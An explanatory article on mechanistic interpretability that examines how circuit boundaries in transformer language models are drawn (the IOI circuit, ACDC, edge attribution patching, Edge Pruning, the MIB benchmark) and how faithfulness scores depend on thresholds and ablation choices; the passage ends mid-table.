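# Circuit boundaries and the faithfulness of mechanistic explanations of neural networks

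## What is a circuit, and what would make it a faithful explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks through their internal parts. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs are good. Because nobody writes the procedure the network follows, researchers have to work it out afterwards. They often do this by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that they take to produce a particular behaviour, and treating the rest as background.

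The boundary of a circuit depends on researchers' choices about which units to list, which prompts to test, and how large an effect a part must have to count. Two careful groups can therefore draw different circuits for the same behaviour in the same network, and it is then unclear in what sense either circuit describes the network itself.

### The network as a graph

Most work on circuits in language models concerns the transformer, the standard architecture for such models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then modifies these vectors using several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. For each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from those with high weights. An MLP block transforms the information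 at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

Heads and MLP blocks communicate through a running total called the residual stream. Each takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, and that heads within a layer contribute to it independently of one another. Because later layers add to the total instead of replacing it, a head in the tenth layer can still use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of such a link as a "virtual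 weight", the product of the matrix the earlier part uses to write to the stream and the matrix the later part uses to read from it.

This makes it natural to draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, together with the input and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the factorized view. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, which gives 11,611 edges. Counting each head's three inputs separately raises the number to 32,491. These inputs are the queries and keys, which set where the head attends, and the values, which set what it copies.

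A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that is said to produce a given behaviour. The rest of the graph is the remainder, and the boundary, or cut, divides the two. A circuit can be a list of heads and MLP blocks (component-level), of connections between them (edge-level), or of single neurons (neuron-level). Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" as an operational term, meaning that what a search finds depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

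### Switching parts off

To test whether a part of a network matters, researchers run the network on a prompt, overwrite that part's output, let the later parts compute as usual, and see whether and how the answer changes. Overwriting the output with a value meant to carry no information about the task is called ablation.

Ablating a part of a network means replacing its output with some other value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the part's output from a run on a different prompt.

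Resampling usually works with a matched pair of inputs. The clean input elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted input is very similar but has a different right answer or none. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the clean input and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Noising copies an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the activation was necessary for that answer. Denoising copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If the model now answers "Rome", the activation was enough to restore that answer.

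Noising and denoising can identify different parts. Suppose a part C works only when both A and B supply the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, so noising identifies both, but denoising only one of them restores nothing. Now suppose C works when either A or B supplies the signal. Noising only one of them has no effect, because the other still carries the answer, so a researcher who ablates parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

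The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find, since a patch only detects what differs between the two inputs. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre reveals the parts that handle the landmark. It doesn't reveal the parts that register that the sentence is in English or that the answer should be a location, because both prompts share those features.

### The indirect-object circuit

Most later work returns to an example from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over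 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They first looked for heads whose output directly changed the logit difference, then for heads that fed into those, and so on. They used path patching, a form of noising that changes what one part of the model sends to another while holding the other routes between heads fixed. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

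| Group | Heads | Reported role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using what the previous token heads left at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" (S is for "subject") |
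| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which makes the prediction less confident |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

Together, the groups implement a rule that a person can follow: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Some of the roles have good independent support. When Wang and colleagues computed what a name mover head would write if it attended fully to a single name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from prompts in which both the position and the identity of the repeated name pointed to the wrong answer. The logit difference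 went from 3.55 in favor of "Mary" to 3.16 in favor of "John".

The headline test ablated the remainder. For every head outside the circuit, and for the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not list them, Wang and colleagues substituted a mean over "ABC" prompts. These follow the same templates with three different names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. Taking the mean separately for each template keeps the grammar and removes the information about who is who. What was left of the network produced a logit difference 0.46 below the original, about 3.10 in place of 3.56, or 87% of it. (The figure moves a good deal under other reasonable ways of running the test, as Miller and colleagues later found.)

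The investigation covered only attention heads, and all twelve MLP blocks were running when the 87% was measured. Those blocks affect the result, since ablating all but the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The score therefore applies to the 26 heads together with a complete set of MLP blocks, whose role the explanation does not cover.

GPT-2 small was already a small model in 2022, and its circuit is now best regarded as a historical starting point. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) describes how three models of three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. It still describes some heads as "negative" in the sense of the IOI work. But its account of one model involves about twenty heads that write information at the labels and about ninety that read it back, and no single head directly contributes more than a small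 part of the answer. With ninety weak readers, it is harder to defend a boundary around the circuit than it was with three name movers.

### Three criteria

To support their case beyond the 87% figure, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, which later papers have used, adapted or disputed. In what follows, M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. F(M) is then the ordinary logit difference of 3.56. C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K removed.

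Faithfulness requires that the circuit perform about as well as the network:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For the IOI circuit, this difference is |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46. Many papers instead report the ratio F(C)/F(M), which is what "faithfulness score" usually means.

Completeness requires that the circuit contain everything the network uses for the task. The need for it shows up in an invented network with two separate chains of parts, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce a logit difference of 3 alone, and which together also produce 3. A researcher finds C₁ and stops. F(M) is 3 and F(C₁) is 3, so the faithfulness gap is zero, although half of the machinery is missing from the explanation. The remedy is to damage circuit and network in the same way and compare them again:

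|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts of C.

If K is the whole of C₁, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, so the circuit's logit difference is 0. The network still has C₂, which gives it a logit difference of 3. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, the worst possible.

Ablating the whole circuit, as in this example, is the simplest version of the test, and some papers use nothing else. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for a circuit of 11 neurons that predicts the word "eat" in a language model. The word kept 95% of its normal probability when all other neurons were set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were. So the circuit is nearly sufficient, but the rest of the model can partly predict the word without it.

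The full criterion is much harder to check because it covers every subset of the circuit's heads, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample. The circuit and the network stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or one whole group at a time. The two differed far more when a greedy search built K one head at a time to increase the difference between them. The incompleteness score then reached 3.09, almost the size of the entire effect. The sets found by the search mixed heads from different groups, and the researchers could not interpret them. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own strictest test, in a way that nobody had explained when they published it.

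Minimality requires that the circuit contain no passengers. Removing a part from an otherwise intact circuit is a poor test, since a similar part may cover for it, so the criterion allows some other parts to go first:

for every part v of C there should be a set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

For example, removing all four S-inhibition heads lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10, counting from zero) raises it to 1.01, so that head's score is 0.77, or 22% of the original logit difference of 3.56. Restoring only head 7.3 raises it to 0.43, which gives a score of 0.19, or about 5%. Two of the backup heads have scores of just 0.04 each. Wang and colleagues counted any score of at least 1% of the original logit difference as a real contribution, and all 26 heads met this lenient standard.

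A cruder circuit, built for comparison, had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer heads from some other groups. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher who chose by faithfulness alone would keep the crude version. The argument for the larger circuit is that random and group-by-group ablations showed the crude one to be less complete, but both did about equally badly under the greedy search.

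### Two meanings of "faithful"

"Faithful" had another meaning in interpretability before it became the name of a score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for an explanation that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, as opposed to a plausible explanation, which merely convinces people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the two meanings separate names. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is roughly what the 2022 criterion measures. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's activations. A list of heads can't be assessed for explanatory faithfulness until someone adds what each head computes, as the IOI paper does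 with its seven roles.

Inferring a matching process from matching outputs requires the premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature they surveyed relied on this premise, mostly without stating it. The premise is false in general, and the IOI task provides a counterexample. "Output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" are different procedures, but they agree on every prompt from the templates, so we can't determine which of them GPT-2 small follows by comparing outputs on those prompts.

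Evidence about the process has to come from something other than the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues obtained some by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. Mary is still the right answer, but both names now occur twice, so a model that relies on spotting repeated names should do worse. As expected, the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John, which leaves Mary as the only name that occurs once, did not hurt performance. These results support the duplicate-detection explanation fairly well.

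Circuits add further ways for outputs to match while the explanation is wrong. In the redundant network with two chains, the faithfulness gap is zero even though "the network does this by means of C₁" is at best half true. The test itself can also produce a misleading match, because ablating the remainder changes the inputs of the parts that stay. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect context distortion. During the 87% test, for example, a name mover head receives a residual stream full of averages, unlike in ordinary use. A circuit can score well because its parts happen to work with the replacement values, whether or not the same parts produce the behaviour in the intact network. The score therefore shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour under test conditions, but not that it does so under normal ones, as the explanation claims.

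Completeness narrows this gap, since it compares circuit and network under many kinds of damage. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes it as the closest available proxy for comparing algorithms, but as too computationally intensive to measure, so researchers still compare input-output behaviour. Perfect faithfulness may also be the wrong goal, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. That seems right for circuits, but a single percentage is a poor measure, because a missing 13% could be noise spread thinly over a hundred heads or the trace of a second mechanism.

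All of these difficulties arise at the circuit's boundary. If nothing lay outside the circuit, there could be no hidden second chain and no need for replacement values. But the whole network passes the tests of faithfulness and completeness trivially and is useless as an explanation, which is why Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask for the fewest causes that are not trivial. A circuit is informative only because it leaves parts out, and each omission implies that the network does not depend on that part for the behaviour. In the IOI work, some of these claims depended on a cutoff that Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Their backup group consists of the eight heads, not already in another group, whose effect exceeded 2%.

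## How is the line between circuit and remainder drawn, and what changes when it moves?

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, deciding at each stage which effects were large enough to follow. Programs now do most of this searching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps. The researcher picks a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then decides which units to treat as nodes of the graph, and then patches activations repeatedly until only the parts that matter remain. Their program automates the last step, but the researcher still does the first two and must also give the program a number that determines where it stops.

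The main programs search by deleting edges one at a time, scoring every edge at once, or training a set of switches that turn edges on and off.

### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the program of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole network and cuts it down. It measures damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Let G be the whole graph, H the part that is left so far, and D(G‖H) the average divergence between the network's normal predictions and those it makes when every deleted edge carries its value from the corrupted input. The search then runs as follows:

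1. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, and set H equal to G.
2. Take the next node and one of the edges that enter it, and delete that edge provisionally.
3. Compute the rise in divergence, D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H).
4. If the rise is smaller than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back. Move on to the next edge.

The test compares H with a slightly smaller version of H rather than with the intact network. Each deletion may therefore add almost τ to the divergence, and the only general limit on the total is τ times the number of deleted edges, which is a weak guarantee when there are tens of thousands of deletions. Whether an edge is deleted also depends on which edges have already been deleted, so the order in which edges are tested can matter. The researcher controls the circuit's size only indirectly, through τ.

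ACDC did well on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, the results varied with the settings. When the objective was to preserve the logit difference, the circuit never included the negative name mover heads, which write against the right answer, because deleting them raises that difference. When the objective was to keep the KL divergence low, the heads appeared only if the threshold τ was very small. The conclusion about whether GPT-2 small's IOI mechanism includes a part that restrains it therefore depended on the objective and the value of τ.

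### Scoring all the edges at once

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node u to node v, let z be u's output on the clean input and z′ its output on the corrupted one. Let L be a loss, usually the logit difference with its sign reversed. The score is

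score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥL,

where ∇ᵥL, the gradient, says how fast the loss changes as each number in v's input changes. The score thus multiplies the change in the signal by the sensitivity of the loss to that signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network are enough to score every edge. The researcher then sorts the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top k.

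The estimate is rough because it treats a curved relationship as a straight line. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the scores and the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27), and the scores were on average about twice as large as they should have been. EAP still matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

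A worse failure occurs where the loss is flat. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 2, then levels off. The activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference by 2. But the slope is zero at the clean value of 3, so EAP scores the edge (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two inputs in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

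score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1, …, m,

where s and s′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted inputs. With m = 5, the value they recommend, and an activation that moves in even steps with the blend, the example has activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope of the loss is −1 at the first three points and 0 at the other two, which averages −0.6. The score is (0 − 3) × (−0.6) = 1.8, close to the true 2.

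EAP-IG does much better than EAP on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), Hanna and colleagues selected circuits of various sizes and discarded any node left without inputs or outputs. This rule removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP had not given a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is necessary for this behaviour. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% faithfulness, while circuits built from exact patching scores passed 80%.

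Even an exact score measures only the effect of removing one edge while all the others stay in place, but isolating a circuit requires removing thousands of edges together.

### Training a mask

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced, considers all the edges jointly. It leaves the network's weights alone and gives each edge a dial m between 0 and 1. Component i then receives the input

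Σⱼ [mⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − mⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is what the earlier component j sends in the current run and ỹⱼ is what it sends on the corrupted input. A dial at 1 leaves the edge intact, a dial at 0 ablates it, and a dial at 0.3 mixes the two signals. Gradient descent adjusts the dials to keep the KL divergence from the normal output low, while a penalty pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target. At the end, the program rounds each dial to 0 or 1, typically at a cutoff of 0.5.

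On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits as faithful as those of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also scales to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found that circuits with roughly 1,550 of those edges (0.04%) matched the model's accuracy at evaluating expressions such as "True and not False". The trained mask still needs a cutoff, and *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) searched for the rounding cutoff that removed 98% of the edges. The resulting circuit need not contain an unbroken path along the residual stream from start to end.

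### One network, two thresholds, two stories

An invented network shows how much can depend on the stopping point. It completes "Anna has a red cup and Ben has a blue cup. Ben's cup is" with "blue". Three heads write to the output, and their contributions add up. In the corrupted prompt both cups are green, so no head favours blue or red and the logit difference between them is zero. A researcher runs ACDC, which deletes an edge whenever doing so lowers the logit difference by less than τ.

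| Head | What it does | Adds to "blue" over "red" | τ = 1.0 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Copies the colour beside the owner's name | +2.6 | Kept | Kept |
| Recency | Copies the last colour in the text | +0.9 | Deleted | Kept |
| Damping | Writes weakly against the colour beside the owner's name | −0.5 | Deleted | Deleted |
| Total | | 3.0 | 2.6 (87%) | 3.5 (117%) |

At τ = 1.0 the researcher reports that the model finds the owner and reads off the colour. At τ = 0.5 the researcher reports that the model also leans towards whichever colour came last. The two accounts give different predictions for a new question, "Anna's cup is". If there is only a lookup head, the model should prefer "red" by 2.6, just as it preferred "blue" for Ben. If there is also a recency head, it still favours "blue", so the margin should shrink to 2.6 − 0.9 = 1.7. The whole network's margin falls from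 3.0 to 1.2, which is below 1.7 because the damping head also works against "red". The smaller circuit does not predict this drop, yet its faithfulness score is nearer to 100%, so a researcher who chose by that score would pick the account with the worse prediction.

The boundary also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt and the size of the components. Suppose the corrupted prompt keeps both cups as they were and ends with "Carl's cup is". The recency head copies "blue" on both inputs, so patching it changes nothing, and ACDC deletes its edge at every positive threshold. Or suppose all three heads sit in one layer and the researcher lists whole attention layers instead of heads. That layer contributes 3.0 and stays in at both thresholds, so the circuit is the same at both, but it no longer separates lookup from recency.

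### The choices that remain

Each method leaves the same four choices open, although they take different forms.

| Method | Unit | Threshold | Prompts | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Any graph the researcher defines; usually heads (split into queries, keys and values) and MLP blocks | τ, the damage allowed per edge | Clean and corrupted inputs | KL divergence or a task measure such as the logit difference |
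| EAP, EAP-IG | The same | k, the number of edges to keep | Clean and corrupted inputs | A measure with a usable gradient; signed or absolute scores |
| Edge Pruning | The same | Target share of deleted edges, and the rounding cutoff | Clean and corrupted inputs | Usually KL divergence plus a penalty on size; changing it can change the circuit |

The objective can also constrain the method. EAP cannot use the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean input, so its gradient is zero for every edge. EAP-IG can use it, because most of its blended inputs produce outputs that differ from the clean output.

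Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one of these choices in *Beyond Patching* by ranking units without corrupted prompts. They take many paraphrases of the same prompts, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and look for directions that the gradients share. A unit ranks high if its layer's gradients agree across prompts and it carries a large share of the common directions. In GPT-2 small, all ten of the top-ranked heads for IOI belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. But the researcher now has to choose the paraphrases, and still has to choose how many of the top units to include in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues also still use corrupted activations to evaluate the ranking.

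After scoring the edges, researchers must also choose which ones to include in the circuit, a step they often mention only in passing. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search because they found that it gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that worked on this step alone. The team dropped edges whose scores changed sign between data samples, reserved a fixed proportion of places for edges with positive scores, and solved an optimisation problem to assemble the edges into a circuit. On most tasks this matched or slightly improved on the standard procedure. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B it did much worse, with an error of 0.45 against 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG (zero is best).

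### Heads and blocks, or single neurons?

Li and Subramani (2026) provide the most thorough evidence on the choice of unit in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They asked whether a task's circuit recurs across prompts and differs from the circuits of other tasks. They used five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions.

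For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored all the nodes and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of nodes that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. "Reuse" is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's own circuit to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy, then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the first loss minus the average of the other five. They did all of this with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same activation differences by a modified gradient that treats attention weights, among other things, as constants.

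| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | MLP neurons, EAP-IG | MLP neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across prompts | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

At the component level, a task's circuit contains nearly the same components for every prompt, but ablating another task's circuit hurts almost as much as ablating the task's own. Ablating a task's own neurons does far more harm than ablating another task's, yet the neurons that recur across prompts make up only about 4% of those any one prompt uses. IOI is an exception, since ablating its own neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. The contrast between the two levels held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

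Part of the component-level result follows from arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% contains about 23 components. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Circuits that each include about 20 of the same 26 blocks must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks, and a model that loses most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A component-level boundary is stable partly because it includes components that the model needs for every task.

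The reuse figure also depends on thresholds. When Li and Subramani required a component to appear in every prompt's list rather than in half of them, average component-level reuse under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%. When they let each list hold 30% of the components, the median rose to 98.0%. Components still recurred much more than neurons at every list size, so the contrast between components and neurons is more trustworthy than either reuse figure.

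Switching scoring methods usually moved the circuit boundary further than switching tasks, such as from addition to science questions. For the same task in the same model, the component-level circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from the direction of patching. RelP takes its gradient at the corrupted input, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients over a path between the clean and corrupted inputs. Even if so, this would not settle which circuit a researcher should publish.

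### When do two networks share a circuit?

Researchers often compare circuits to find out whether two tasks or two models rely on the same mechanism, but the overlap between circuits is a weak guide to this. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a country from its capital with one for naming a category from its members ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems"). The circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task, probably because the category circuit is much larger. A single overlap figure can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

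The choice of what to extract and how to compare it can affect the result of a circuit comparison more than the networks do. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied this by training small transformers to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. Each prompt lists some known facts and a goal, and the model must produce the next step. In a simple task, the prompt supplies proofs of p and q, and the model must combine them into a proof of "p and q". A compound task asks for "(p and q) or r" with no proof of r, so the model must choose the left side and then combine p and q. Because Sheng and Fu fixed the rules and randomised the names and irrelevant facts, they could be fairly sure that differences between circuits did not come from differences in the task.

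From each model they extracted three objects:

- The core circuit is a compact set of attention outputs and neurons that is enough to keep the model's answer right.
- The extended support graph comes from the same kind of search over a wider range of parts, including those that read information, route it and write it back.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest set, among the sizes they tried, that keeps the loss under a chosen budget.

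Each of the three fits some researcher's definition of "the circuit", but they contain different kinds of nodes, so Sheng and Fu compared only circuits with the same kinds of nodes.

They then asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero shared a circuit. For each extracted graph, they counted the connections passing through each attention head, took the ten heads with the most, and computed the overlap between the two models' lists. The overlap was 0.666, or about eight heads in common out of ten, but most of this apparent evidence for a shared mechanism came from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal counts, and the program took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same low-numbered heads in both models. When the researchers broke ties at random, without changing the networks, the extracted graphs or the scores, the overlap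 fell to 0.028, or about half a head in ten.

A comparison of groups of connections gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random draws weighted by score. High overlaps also need a baseline. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse model, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

None of this shows that the two models use different algorithms. Sheng and Fu describe two examples in which both models follow the same broad route, from reading the relevant facts to raising the score of the right proof step, through different components. Comparing lists of heads cannot reveal this similarity. They learned more by ablating the sparse model's nodes that belonged to a compound task's core circuit but not to the circuits of its simple parts. Accuracy on the compound tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and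 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple ones stayed above 99%. They recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit state the graph type, extraction rule, threshold, tie-breaking method and a random baseline.

### Scoring every size at once

If no single threshold is right, one can try many. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, do this so that methods can compete without the threshold deciding the winner. They begin with the faithfulness ratio F(C)/F(M), adjusted so that a circuit that recovers nothing scores 0:

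f(C) = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)],

where ∅ is the empty circuit, which leaves every part of the network ablated. They compute f for circuits that contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, draw a curve through the results, and take two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

where k runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher and rewards parts that help the model do the task. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is best at 0 and rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its weaknesses. Mueller and colleagues separated them because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both aims. In the cup example, CPR favours the 117% circuit over the 87% one, and CMD favours the 87% circuit.

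EAP-IG did best on average across four tasks and four language models. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Searches that score whole nodes did badly, with 0.38 for the simplest version. One likely reason is that the benchmark counts a node as equivalent to all its outgoing edges, which makes circuits built from nodes large by definition. Exact patching, which EAP estimates, scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, possibly because it takes so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples.

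CPR and CMD can also lead the same method to different circuits. In the 2025 contest that Arad and colleagues describe, a method that averages several kinds of score had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small. These figures must belong to different series of circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 means that f averages 2.43, which would make the CMD at least 1.43. The circuits behind the CPR figure favour the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the network does, which makes them poor descriptions of the network. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding strong negative parts, because the method puts them in its small circuits, which then perform badly.

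The averaging also gives little weight to circuits small enough for people to study. Both areas count every percentage point of edges equally, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score. Suppose a method recovers nothing at any tested size up to 2% and everything from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's, even though it failed completely in the 1–2% range that Hanna and colleagues aim for.

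*MIB* includes a model trained to contain a specified IOI circuit, so that methods can be checked against a known answer. A score of 1 on this test means that a method ranks every true edge above every false one, and 0.5 is chance. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78 and the main version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, although EAP-IG had the better CMD in ten of eleven comparisons on ordinary models. One artificial model is not much evidence, but the result suggests that the methods that best preserve behaviour are not always the best at finding the parts that produce it.

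The benchmark also fixes the prompts and the measure, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these largely define the task. For instance, if the corrupted IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the model has to tell the right name from a random name rather than Mary from John. Averaging produces a score for a search method, not a circuit, so someone who wants to know whether the recency head belongs to the explanation of the cup sentence still has to choose a point on the curve.

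## How much does the score depend on what replaces the remainder?

The averaging in *MIB* reduces the influence of any single threshold, but every point on its curve still depends on what the researcher substitutes for the parts outside the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) points out that a circuit specifies a subgraph but not a model that can run. For example, a name mover head reads a residual stream to which dozens of other parts have written, and the researcher has to decide what the head receives from any of those parts that lie outside the circuit.

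For the Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", researchers could replace the remainder's values with zeros, their averages over many such prompts, or their values from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. With zeros, the circuit has to supply both the information that a year should come next and the lower limit of 73. The 1901 values still carry the information that a year should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the limit.

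### Six choices

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six such decisions in a test. The six are shown here with the options that Wang and colleagues chose for their 87% figure.

| Choice | Options | In the 87% test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks, separate queries, keys and values, neurons, or learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
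| Value | Zero, mean, another prompt's value, or noise | Mean over ABC prompts |
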